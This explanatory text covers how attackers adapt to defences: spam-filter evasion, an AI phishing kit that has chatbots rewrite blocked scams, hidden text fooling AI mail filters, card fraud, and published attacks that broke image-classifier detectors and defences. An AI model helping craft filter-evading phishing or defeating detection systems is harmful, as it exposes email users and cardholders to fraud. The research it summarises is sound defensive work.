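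The next filters used general properties of the picture, such as its colours, proportions and how much of it was text, instead of reading the words. Some detected the distortion itself, much as a Bayesian filter learns to treat "vi@gra" as a sign of spam. Image spam declined from mid-2007 and had almost disappeared by 2008, apart from a brief return in 2011. Better detection was probably only part of the reason. Pictures also take much more bandwidth than text, so a spammer who used them could send fewer messages in the same time.

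### Evidence that a spammer can't simply rewrite

All these tricks change the content of a message, so a filter that looks at other evidence can still catch the spam. Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues showed this almost by accident in their 2007 paper, *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters*. They automatically replaced suspicious words in 100 spam messages with synonyms. The Bayesian component of SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, gave its most suspicious score to 30 percent of the original messages but only 2 percent of the rewritten ones.

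The attack still had little effect on SpamAssassin's final decisions. SpamAssassin added the Bayesian score to points from other checks, including a blocklist of links known from spam. Rewording the sales pitch did not get around the blocklist, because the spammer still needed a link to the shop. Five points were enough to block a message, and some links earned more than ten on their own.

The sender's internet address provides similar evidence. Blocklists record machines that have recently sent spam, and one list in 2008 held four to six million addresses at a time. During a large spam campaign that spring, most mail systems accepted a smaller share of a machine's messages after it appeared on the list, although filters that had learned the campaign's wording may have caused some of the drop.

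Reputation is of limited use if senders can pretend to be someone else, which the original design of email lets them do. Three later standards address this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature that the receiving server can check against a key published by the domain.
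- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) requires at least one of these checks to succeed for the domain that the reader sees in the "From" line. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject or quarantine messages that fail.

Email authentication doesn't show that a message is honest. A spammer can register a new domain and authenticate mail sent from it, but then has to build a reputation for that domain and can't rely on the reputation of, for example, a bank's domain.

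Large providers have turned these standards into conditions of delivery. Since February 2024 Gmail has applied special rules to anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to its users, according to Expanded Ramblings' *Gmail Statistics (2026)*. According to Leave Me Alone, an email clean-up service, Google asks senders to authenticate their mail and, for marketing, to offer a one-click unsubscribe that takes effect within 48 hours. It also asks them to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent. A complaint limit doesn't depend on how a message is worded, so spammers can't get around it with a good word attack.

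User reports also supply the fresh labels needed to retrain filters quickly, and a large provider gets them within minutes of a campaign's start. Retraining has to be fast because the attacks change quickly. Google states that 63 percent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

### What the providers' figures measure

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. These figures imply that up to 10,000 bad messages a minute get through, or about 14 million a day. Spread over the 2.5 billion users that Google claimed in 2024, that is at most about one message per user every six months.

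Google can count the messages it blocks, but it has to estimate how much spam it misses, largely from user reports. The 99.9 percent figure also depends on the definition of spam, which may not include a newsletter that the recipient never wanted. The figure doesn't measure false positives, the legitimate mail that Gmail loses in order to block that much spam.

An average over all bad mail can also hide poor results against the most dangerous part of it. Gmail blocks 100 million phishing attempts a day, according to *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios* (Ramírez, 2026). That is less than 1 percent of the about 14 billion messages it blocks in total. If the 99.9 percent figure covers all kinds of bad mail, Gmail could miss one phishing message in ten and still reach that figure, provided it missed very little else.

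Google's claims of improvement also need careful reading. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, says new protections led users to report 35 percent fewer scams than a year earlier, but users would also report fewer scams if the scams became more convincing. 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024) says a language model trained on spam and phishing helps Gmail block 20 percent more spam. A filter that already stopped 99.9 percent of spam can't stop 20 percent more of the same mail, so the two figures must have different baselines.

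### What a spam message earned

A filter that misses some spam can still do a lot of good if the spammer's profit margin is thin. In 2008 researchers measured that margin from inside Storm, a large network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran a few of the machines that passed instructions to the rest, and changed the links in the outgoing messages to lead to a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy's website. The copy took no money but recorded visitors who tried to pay.

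| Stage of the pharmacy campaign (26 days) | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages that Storm tried to send | 347,590,389 |
| Messages that receiving mail servers accepted (estimate) | 82,700,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 |

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, which is about $8 per million messages. At the time, spammers for hire reportedly charged a little under $80 per million, so anyone paying that price would have lost most of their money. The researchers inferred that Storm's owners were probably advertising the pharmacy themselves. Since they had seen only about 1.5 percent of the network, they estimated that the whole campaign took in around $7,000 a day. They warned against applying the rate to other campaigns, because it was based on only 28 orders from a single campaign.

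Test messages were cheap too. Lowd and Meek's most thorough attack needed 62,000 of them against naive Bayes, which would have cost about $5 at $80 per million.

### The banks behind the spam

Spammers could replace most of what they used for a few dollars, but the sellers they advertised also needed a bank to take card payments. In 2011, researchers bought goods advertised in spam and found that three banks handled the payments for over 95 percent of them. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain in *Priceless* that this was a weak point because a seller can replace a blocked web address within minutes, while a new bank account for such a risky business can take weeks to arrange. The old bank may also keep hundreds of thousands of dollars that it was holding to cover refunds.

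Owners of the copied brands began making test purchases to identify the sellers' accounts, and then complained to Visa and Mastercard. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years and found that nearly all the accounts that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. But of 48 accounts that went out of use after a complaint, 33 belonged to sellers who moved to another bank. The researchers' later purchases all failed in only 10 of the 48 cases, or 21 percent, compared with 18 percent for accounts that closed without any complaint.

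Persistent complaints made the difference. In one campaign, a company complained about every network selling counterfeit software, and complained again each time a network opened a new account. By late 2011, a member of a Russian-language forum was writing that all such networks had closed. But at least two kept their accounts by dropping that company's products and selling only those of other companies.

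The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and they adapted. Some disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries in the codes banks use to identify what a business sells. The share of pharmacy transactions with a false code rose from about 10 percent at the start of the study to about 70 percent in its last two months. Other pharmacies tried to filter out the investigators by telephoning new customers, demanding photo ID or refusing certain cards. These checks also blocked real customers. One advertiser complained that only about a tenth of orders went through after a pharmacy network began asking for ID. By 2016, payment processors were also sharing blacklists of suspected investigators, according to a talk by McCoy (2016).

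### What AI-written mail has changed

Language models make it easy to reword a message, which undermines any filter that relies on familiar phrasing. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) reports a warning from Proofpoint, an email security company, that AI-written phishing lacks many of the signals that detectors look for. Proofpoint sells an alternative kind of detection, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Criminals do seem to be using the tools. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Google sued a suspected Chinese group, accusing it of using Google's own model, Gemini, to help build spam.

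The larger change may be that software can now run the whole cycle of testing and revision. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes TheMailer, a $6,000 phishing kit that tests scam emails against spam filters and has chatbots rewrite the blocked ones until they get through. Lowd and Meek's attacker did something similar with single words, but a chatbot can replace whole sentences and keep the message readable. Storm's pharmacy earned $8 per million messages, and at that rate a buyer would have to send 750 million messages to recover the kit's price. The kit makes more sense for phishing, where one stolen password can be worth far more than a sale of pills.

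Many AI-based filters are also vulnerable to an old trick, hidden text. Barracuda, another security company, has counted more than a million phishing emails since April 2026 that contain hidden innocent words, according to Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*. The senders set these words in a font of size zero or place them outside the visible part of the message. Conventional filters have long checked for hidden text, but many AI-based ones process it the same way as visible text. Developers could train them to tell the difference, but Barracuda finds that most haven't. Its count doesn't show how many of the emails reached an inbox.

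Barracuda advises comparing the visible text with the hidden text, and checking the links, the sender's reputation and the authentication results. Better writing doesn't help a scammer pass most of those checks, but a hijacked account does, because its mail comes from a real sender with a good reputation and passes authentication.

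## What happened to card fraud when new protections were added?

For decades, payment cards carried only a magnetic stripe, which gave terminals the same data at every purchase, including the card number and expiry date. Criminals can copy this data by hiding a reader in a cash machine or fuel pump, which is called skimming. They can then write it onto a blank card and shop with that card until the bank blocks the number.

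A chip card holds a secret key that the terminal never sees. For each payment, the chip uses the key to compute a new code, which the card's issuing bank checks. Each code is valid for only one payment, so recording it doesn't help a criminal. For chip payments, the code therefore works much like a built-in limit. The chip card standard is called EMV, after Europay, Mastercard and Visa.

Chip cards were still vulnerable through the magnetic stripe, which banks kept for terminals that couldn't read chips. A criminal can copy a stripe onto a card with a deliberately damaged chip. When a chip terminal fails to read the chip, it may fall back to the stripe and accept the payment, so the criminal doesn't have to break the chip's cryptography. The same problem arises with AI agents that can achieve the same effect through several tools.

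When US banks began issuing chip cards, Ross Anderson and Steven Murdoch predicted in *EMV* that fraud would take some time to fall, because banks would keep accepting the magnetic stripe during the many years it took to upgrade every terminal. *The Future of U.S. Fraud in a Post-EMV Environment* (King, 2019) describes what happened in Australia, which had begun the switch earlier. Shops there faced deadlines for chip terminals in 2013 and 2014, but cash machines had until the end of 2016. Counterfeit fraud rose after the shops' deadlines, because criminals could still use copied cards at cash machines, and then fell sharply in 2017.

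### Counterfeit fraud on US debit cards

The main US deadline for the move to chip cards was October 2015. For both credit cards and ordinary debit cards, the share of in-person payments in which a chip terminal read a chip rose from less than 5 percent that year to nearly 90 percent in 2022. Hayashi (2025) examined debit card fraud over this period in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*.

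She measured fraud in basis points (hundredths of a percent). A rate of 9 basis points means $9 of fraud for every $10,000 spent. The table shows counterfeit fraud as a share of in-person spending. The 2023 figures come from Hayashi's February 2026 update for the Kansas City Fed.

| Debit card network | 2015 | 2017 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, Mastercard and Discover | 9.0 | 6.6 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
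| Networks that traditionally use PINs | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

An early improvement on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks had disappeared by 2021. In Australia and France, the counterfeit fraud rate that year was about 0.1 basis points for credit and debit cards combined, so a chip system can nearly eliminate counterfeiting.

Hayashi suggests that skimming may partly explain the US rise after 2017, with criminals using copied cards at terminals that had no chip reader or that fell back to the stripe when the chip failed. The evidence is indirect, because the increase in skimming she cites dates from 2022 and 2023, and she infers that it may have begun earlier. Petrol stations also had until October 2020 to upgrade, so the stripe stayed in regular use at one of the places where criminals like to skim.

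Fraud with lost or stolen cards also rose on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, from 1.6 basis points in 2015 to 4.5 in 2021. A chip produces valid codes even when a thief is using the card. Many countries paired the chip with a PIN for this reason, but these US networks kept the signature instead and then dropped it in 2018.

The data come only from large banks, whose cards account for more than two-thirds of US debit spending, and they leave out credit and prepaid cards. The banks didn't report how much of their customers' spending was in person, so Hayashi assumed the same share as in the whole industry. If their customers shop online more than average, the true in-person fraud rates are higher than hers. She also counted all fraud with lost or stolen cards as in-person fraud, though some of it may have happened online.

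### What Visa's 70 percent measures

Visa (2017) reported a much better result, a 70 percent drop in counterfeit fraud between December 2015 and September 2017 at merchants that had completed the chip upgrade. SecurityWeek's *Chip Cards Lead to 70% Drop in Counterfeit Fraud* did not mention that the figure covers only those merchants.

Fraud figures depend heavily on which merchants are counted. In an earlier release, Visa counted a location as fully upgraded only if at least 80 percent of its in-person payment value came from chip cards in chip terminals. Such a shop takes few magnetic-stripe payments, which leaves little room for counterfeiting. Criminals could also move to another shop. In early Visa data reported by Time, counterfeit transactions fell by more than 18 percent at five merchants that had begun accepting chips and rose by more than 11 percent at five that hadn't. Ten merchants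 are a small sample, but the pattern is consistent with fraud moving between shops.

Visa (2018) reported that counterfeit fraud fell 80 percent between September 2015 and September 2018 at US merchants that had upgraded to chip readers, and 48 percent across all US merchants. By March 2019, the declines had reached 87 and 62 percent (Visa, 2019).

The 62 percent fall is harder to reconcile with Hayashi's results. Visa counted dollars of fraud and Hayashi divided fraud by spending, but accounting for that difference widens the gap, since the rate falls faster than the dollar amount when spending grows. The gap may be explained by Visa's inclusion of credit cards, where counterfeiting may have fallen further, or by the periods covered. Visa's figures stop in March 2019 and Hayashi's run to 2021, so some of the fraud may have returned after Visa's figures end. The early fall does seem to have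 been real, as King reports that in-person fraud on all US cards dropped from 12.2 basis points in 2015 to 9.3 in 2016. The Federal Reserve hasn't published comparable figures for credit cards since then.

### Did the fraud move online?

A chip protects a payment only when a terminal reads it. Online shops ask for the card number, which criminals can still steal and reuse, so many people expected fraud to move online.

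By 2017, counterfeit fraud on British cards had fallen to £24.2 million, while fraud online, by telephone and by mail order stood at £409.4 million. King found that total card fraud in Britain had grown by 55 percent since 2010, but spending had grown faster, so the fraud rate fell from 7.4 to 7.0 basis points. In Australia, the rate nearly doubled over the same years, from 3.8 to 7.5 basis points, and remote payments accounted for 85 percent of losses in 2017.

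*Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States After the Migration to Chip* (Hayashi, 2025) found no such surge for debit cards when chips arrived in the United States. On the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks, the rate of online and other remote fraud rose from 14.3 basis points in 2013 to 16.9 in 2015, before chips could have had much effect. It rose by less than 2 basis points over the next two years and by slightly more than 2 over the two years after that.

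Hayashi offers two explanations for the missing surge in online fraud. The first is that criminals had less reason to move online while skimming still worked and a stolen card needed no PIN. The second is that Americans were already buying a lot online by 2015, so banks and merchants had adopted tools against online fraud, whereas countries that switched to chips in the early 2000s had few such tools. If the first explanation is right, the missing surge partly reflects how little in-person fraud the chip had blocked.

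The card networks drew a more favourable conclusion. In American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong*, a Visa executive said that online fraud was growing in dollars but not as a share of sales, and a Mastercard executive said the company hadn't seen many spikes. Mark Horwedel, head of a merchants' association, disagreed and called online fraud "the low-hanging fruit for fraudsters". Merchants usually pay for online fraud, so both they and the networks had an interest in how it was described.

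King reports other official data showing that the remote fraud rate for all US cards, including credit cards, rose from 15.5 to 18.7 basis points between 2015 and 2016. This one-year increase is larger than the two-year increase Hayashi found for debit cards, so some credit card fraud may have moved to remote payments. The Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*, its December 2025 report on debit cards, also states that fraud moved from shops to remote payments after chips came in.

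Total fraud can also change a lot while the fraud rate stays stable. Remote debit spending on the Visa, Mastercard and Discover networks grew from $360 billion in 2011 to $1.8 trillion in 2021, and fraud grew with it. Some of that growth would have happened without chips, because honest customers were moving online too. But the loss rate on all debit and prepaid cards from large banks also rose, from 7.8 basis points in 2011 to 17.6 in 2023. The rate might have risen more without chips.

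### Strong customer authentication in Europe

To combat online fraud, European Union law began requiring strong customer authentication in 2020. The payer must prove their identity in two independent ways, for example with a password and a registered phone. For a remote payment, the resulting code is valid only for one amount and one payee, so a thief who intercepts it can't use it to pay someone else.

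The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) covers the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). It found that in 2024, the fraud rate for card payments within the area was twice as high without strong authentication as with it. For payments to sellers outside the area, where the law may not require strong authentication, the rate was three times as high without it.

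These comparisons probably overstate the effect, because the two groups of payments differ in other ways. Among bank transfers, those with strong authentication had a higher fraud rate than those without it, which the EBA and ECB attributed to the kinds of payment involved. For example, customers don't need strong authentication to move money between their own accounts, and criminals rarely target such transfers. The mix of payments could similarly inflate the measured effect for cards.

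The law exempts several kinds of payment from authentication to save customers trouble, and the EBA and ECB suspect that criminals target these exemptions. In 2024, remote card payments that skipped authentication had fraud rates of 1 to 17 basis points, depending on the reason for skipping it. The rate for all remote card payments was 9.1 basis points, so only some of the exemptions look especially risky. This is a fairer comparison than the rate of 3.3 for all card payments, which includes payments in shops, where fraud is rare.

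Contactless payments in shops are exempt up to certain limits, and their fraud rate rounded to zero. Small online payments can also be exempt, but their fraud rate was about 10 basis points. A thief needs the physical card to make a contactless payment but only a stolen card number to pay online.

### Scams that use the victim's own authorisation

Criminals can also persuade customers to complete the authentication themselves. In an authorised payment scam, the victim sends the money, perhaps because a caller claiming to be from the bank's fraud department says it must go to a "safe" account. Tying the authentication code to the amount and payee doesn't help, because the details on the screen match what the victim intends.

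Fraud in which a criminal manipulated the payer rose from 65 percent of the value of fraudulent bank transfers in 2023 to 74 percent in 2024. Total transfer fraud grew by 24 percent to €2.5 billion, so this kind of fraud grew from about €1.3 billion to €1.85 billion, while other transfer fraud fell slightly. The EBA (2025) concluded that strong authentication still works against the fraud it was meant to stop, but that manipulation needs different measures.

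Better card protection is only one possible reason for the increase, so the increase doesn't prove displacement. Scammers may also have found it easier to reach people through social networks, which the EBA and ECB describe as a common way to find and groom victims. Authorised scams also predate the European rules. British banks first collected figures on them in 2017, when losses came to £236 million, almost a quarter of all payment fraud in the country.

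One newer measure checks whether the payee's name matches the account before the customer sends the money. Most payment providers in the euro area have had to offer it since October 2025. It can reveal that an account is in the wrong name, though a scammer can give the victim an excuse for the mismatch in advance.

### Testing stolen cards

Banks also use fraud-scoring models, which use details such as the amount, the shop, the device and the customer's habits to estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. If the score is too high, the bank declines the payment or asks for more proof.

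Criminals can probe this system with small payments, a practice called card testing. Suppose a criminal buys 1,000 stolen card numbers, of which 200 still work. They charge $1 to each card, perhaps through a charity's donation page, and the 200 approvals show which cards to use for larger purchases. The cardholders may not notice such a small charge. By varying the shop, the amount or the time of day, the criminal can also learn which payments the model lets through, much as Lowd and Meek's spammer learned which words to add.

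Testing a card is riskier than sending a test email, because a suspicious bank can block the card. A bank or shop can also look for bursts of tiny payments from one device. European rules cap the number or total value of small payments a customer can make before authenticating again. This limits repeated use of one card, but it doesn't stop someone from testing 1,000 cards once each.

According to the EBA and ECB, card criminals seldom need to deceive the cardholder, partly because they can test large volumes of card numbers. The average fraudulent card payment in 2024 was €76, compared with €2,155 for a fraudulent bank transfer. The EBA and ECB suggest that criminals may keep card payments small to avoid detection or authentication, although €76 was still about twice the average card payment.

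In Europe, providers with low fraud rates can also use a risk analysis to exempt remote payments from strong authentication. Payments that these analyses rated as low-risk had a fraud rate of 8 to 9 basis points in 2024, barely below the 9.1 for all remote card payments. The figures don't show whether the analyses were poor at picking out safe payments or criminals had learned what a safe payment looks like.

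### Why the labels come late

A bank that wants to retrain its fraud model needs to know which recent payments were fraudulent, and it often finds out only when a customer complains. US rules give debit card customers 60 days after receiving a statement to report an unauthorised payment on it. With monthly statements, a customer could report a payment from early in the month about 90 days later and still meet the deadline. Many customers complain much sooner, especially if their phone alerts them to each payment, but a $1 payment made to test a stolen card number is easy to overlook.

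A fraudulent payment looks legitimate in the bank's records until someone complains. If the bank retrains its model on last month's data, it may teach the model that the newest kind of fraud is normal. If it waits three months for better labels, criminals have three months to use the new method. Banks wait much longer for labels than large mail providers do, so they more often adapt more slowly than attackers, who then have the advantage of moving second.

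Some payments are never correctly labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Under the main European direct debit scheme, payers can claim a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason, and banks don't have to investigate whether the cause was fraud. Thirteen countries reported no direct debit fraud for 2024, probably because it went unrecorded. When a bank declines payments, it may never learn which of them were legitimate.

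### Who pays, and who can prevent the loss

The US deadline of October 2015 changed who paid for counterfeit card fraud in shops. Before then, the bank that issued the card generally paid. Afterwards, the merchant paid if the card had a chip and the shop had no terminal to read it. The bank still paid if both it and the merchant had adopted chips, or if neither had. This gave merchants a strong reason to upgrade, and the number of locations accepting chip cards grew from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in June 2019.

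The rule did less about fallback, in which a terminal reads a card's stripe because the chip is damaged. When a counterfeit card is used this way at a chip terminal, the bank generally bears the loss, so the merchant has little financial reason to turn the customer away, although the bank can decline the payment. In American Banker's article, Visa's executive said fallback made up only 2.6 percent of fraud but that its share was rising, and urged merchants to watch for people making several such payments in a row.

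US merchants usually pay for online fraud unless they use 3D Secure, a system that asks the cardholder for extra proof such as a one-time password. When they use it, the bank is liable instead. American merchants have still adopted it less widely than merchants in Europe or Australia, perhaps because an extra step at checkout can lose a sale.

Between 2011 and 2023, banks' share of losses on US debit and prepaid cards fell from 59.8 to 28.3 percent, according to the Federal Reserve. Merchants' share rose from 38.3 to 49.9 percent, largely because people bought more online. Cardholders' share rose from less than 2 percent to 21.8 percent, driven especially by prepaid cards and counterfeit fraud. Hayashi suggests that customers may be reporting fraud later or that banks may have become stricter about refunds, but she found no firm explanation.

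When Britain introduced chip-and-PIN cards, Anderson, Bond and Murdoch warned in *Chip and Spin* that customers seemed to have the most to lose. Murdoch and Anderson later argued in *Security Protocols and Evidence* that we can hope for good decisions from banks as long as the banks pay for the consequences.

In Europe, customers bore about 85 percent of the losses from fraudulent bank transfers in 2024. The EBA and ECB think this may be partly because some banks treat any payment made with strong authentication as authorised by the customer, even if a scammer was behind it. The split varies by country, and in Austria payment providers bore about 40 percent. Customers who lose money can be more careful next time, but only the bank can retrain its fraud model or hold back a suspicious transfer.

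## Why were most defences of image classifiers broken?

Researchers who invent defences for image classifiers publish the design and often release the code, so other researchers can attack with white-box access and measure how much of the claimed protection remains. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that later analysis had shown more than thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective by 2025. Banks and mail providers keep most details of their filters secret, so outsiders can't measure how well those filters would resist an attacker with full knowledge of them.

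### Computing an adversarial example

An image classifier receives each image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Each photograph has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1.

The classifier computes a probability for each class. Its loss, L, measures its error and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct class. A probability of 95 percent gives a loss of 0.05, and a probability of 5 percent gives a loss of 3.0. Developers train the classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise the loss.

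The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each of the 3,072 values, the gradient is the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. The software that trains networks can compute all these rates in one pass. The attacker also has to limit the change, since otherwise they could swap the photograph for a different one. A common limit, written ε, is 8/255 for each colour value, or about 0.031, a change people hardly notice.

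A linear classifier with four pixels shows how this works. Suppose it labels an image "cat" when the following score is positive and "dog" when it is negative:

score = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₄

The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) scores 0.3, so the classifier labels it "cat". The gradient of this score is the list of weights, (2, −1, 3, −2). The attacker lowers the pixels with positive weights and raises the others, each by the limit of 0.05, which gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65). The score falls by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, to −0.1, and the label becomes "dog".

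The effect grows with the number of pixels. If a linear classifier has 3,072 weights with an average size of 0.01, changing each input by 8/255 can move its score by 0.96. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.02, so a classifier can cope well with noise and still be easy to fool on purpose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Their attack changed every pixel by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. One network misclassified 89.4 percent of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent.

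A network's gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead:

1. Start from a random image within the limit around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α, upwards where the gradient is positive and downwards where it is negative.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than ε from the original. This is the projection.
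5. Repeat from step 2, perhaps 100 times.

In symbols, with y for the correct label:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)))

If a colour value starts at 0.500 and α is 0.01, it may go to 0.510, 0.520 and 0.530, and the projection stops it at 0.531. The method works if the loss rises as the attack gets closer to success and if the gradient points in a useful direction. Most of the defences that seemed to work had interfered with one of these conditions without making the classifier much harder to fool.

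### Detectors as part of the target

By 2017, most attempts to make classifiers label adversarial examples correctly had failed, and researchers were trying to detect and reject these examples instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some used a second neural network, and others used statistical tests or checked whether blurring the image or randomising the network changed the result.

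The table shows four of them. The size of a change is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits.

| Detector | Detected when the attacker ignored it | Average change needed without the detector | Average change needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (MNIST) | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
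| Separate network (MNIST) | 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Randomised network (MNIST) | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

An attacker who knew about the separate network beat it every time, with changes only about 10 percent larger. Carlini and Wagner achieved this by treating the classifier and detector as one classifier with an additional class, "adversarial". They defined its score as

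score of "adversarial" = (D + 1) × highest score of any ordinary class

where D is the detector's output, which is positive when it flags the image. Suppose the highest ordinary score is 10. If D is 0.5, "adversarial" scores 15 and wins. If D is −0.2, it scores 8 and loses. An image that makes "truck" the top class of this combined classifier has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, and the attacker can search for it with an ordinary attack algorithm. The detector adds a condition for the attacker to satisfy, but the attacker has thousands of pixel values with which to satisfy it.

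The randomised network was harder to beat. This defence classified each image 30 times, with random parts of the network switched off each time, and flagged the image if the outputs varied too much. When Carlini and Wagner first combined this test with the classifier in a single function, the defence still caught 60 percent of their attacks, because the function was badly suited to gradient descent. They then attacked many fixed versions of the network at once, and 98 percent of the attacks succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the attacks had to change the image about five times as much as they did without the defence, though the change was still too small to see. They considered this the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken.

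Another detector worked because of a quirk in the MNIST digits. It looked for unusual patterns of variation in the pixels, and it could tell adversarial digits from ordinary ones because the attacks had turned the borders, which are almost always black, very slightly grey. An attacker can leave the border unchanged, and the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10 photographs.

Keeping the detector's weights secret didn't help much either. An attacker who used different data to train a copy of the network with the extra class fooled the original 98 percent of the time, with changes 4 percent larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

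The inventors of these detectors had mostly tested them against attacks, often weak ones, aimed at the classifier alone. The detector that read inner layers caught 99 percent of simple attacks, which made it look much better than the 81 percent in the table. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the inventors hadn't released their code, so some of the originals may have been slightly stronger. Using several detectors together doesn't solve the problem. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked combinations of weak defences in *Adversarial Example Defenses* and found them not much stronger than their individual parts.

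### Defences that hid the gradient

After this, more researchers tested their defences with PGD and similar attacks, and new defences appeared that seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers argued that their methods resisted white-box attacks, but none offered a proof. Seven of the methods seemed strong because their gradients were missing or misleading.

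One of these, thermometer encoding, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. If the attacker raises the value to 0.67, the row stays the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier still makes mistakes on slightly altered images, but the attacker can't find them by following the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the classifier's output, but replaced its sudden jumps with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong but accurate enough to guide the attack over many steps.

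A defence can also hide the gradient by being random. One method randomly resized each image and added a random border, so a gradient computed for one version was unreliable for the next. Its inventors had dismissed an attack on many random versions as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of versions at each step of their attack, which succeeded on every image.

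PixelDefend used a second model to repaint the image as a more typical one before passing it to the classifier. The repainting involved so many successive calculations that the gradient became useless. The attackers computed the gradient as if the repainting changed nothing, because the repainted image was close to the original.

| Defence | Accuracy under the inventors' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
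|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

The original results for thermometer encoding gave reason to doubt its evaluation. With adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify altered images, its accuracy was 80 percent under a white-box attack and 67 percent under a black-box attack. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, so the white-box attack must have been failing for some reason other than the defence's robustness. An evaluation is also suspect if one large step works better than many small ones, or if random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD misses. The clearest sign is an attack that fails even with no limit on the change, because an attacker who can turn every photograph into the same grey rectangle can defeat any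 classifier.

### Defences whose inventors had tried to break them

The proportion of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this testing had made the defences reliable. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and got around all of them. Most of the inventors had seriously tried to break their own defences, although at least three of the papers had no proper adaptive attack.

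| Defence (CIFAR-10) | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping only the strongest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Several networks trained to differ from each other | 48% | 0% |
| Several networks combined through an error-correcting code | 57% | under 5% |
| Mixing the image with other images | about 57% | 44% |
| Deleting random pixels and reconstructing them | 35% | 15% |
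| Classifier with adversarially trained detectors | 30% | 11% |

Many of the original attacks had stopped too early. The second defence in the table was originally tested with ten steps of PGD, and breaking it required no new ideas. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. With 50 steps it fell to 20 percent, and with 250 steps to 10 percent. Repeating the attack from three random starting points brought it to 7 percent, and a different kind of attack reduced it to zero.

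Other inventors had tested their defences using a loss that didn't match the attacker's goal. In the last defence in the table, each class had its own detector, and only the detector for the predicted class mattered. The inventors' attack tried to fool any detector except the one for the correct class, so it could use up the permitted change on a detector for a class the classifier didn't predict. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong class at a time, got the classifier to predict it and then tried to fool only that class's detector.

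A defence called *The Odds are Odd* added random noise to an image and flagged it if the class scores shifted unusually. Standard attacks produced unusual shifts, because some push the classifier to extreme confidence and others stop just across the border between two classes. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary photograph of another class and altered the target image until its scores matched the photograph's. A refined version of this attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector never flagged it, although the inventors had reported a detection rate of 71 percent.

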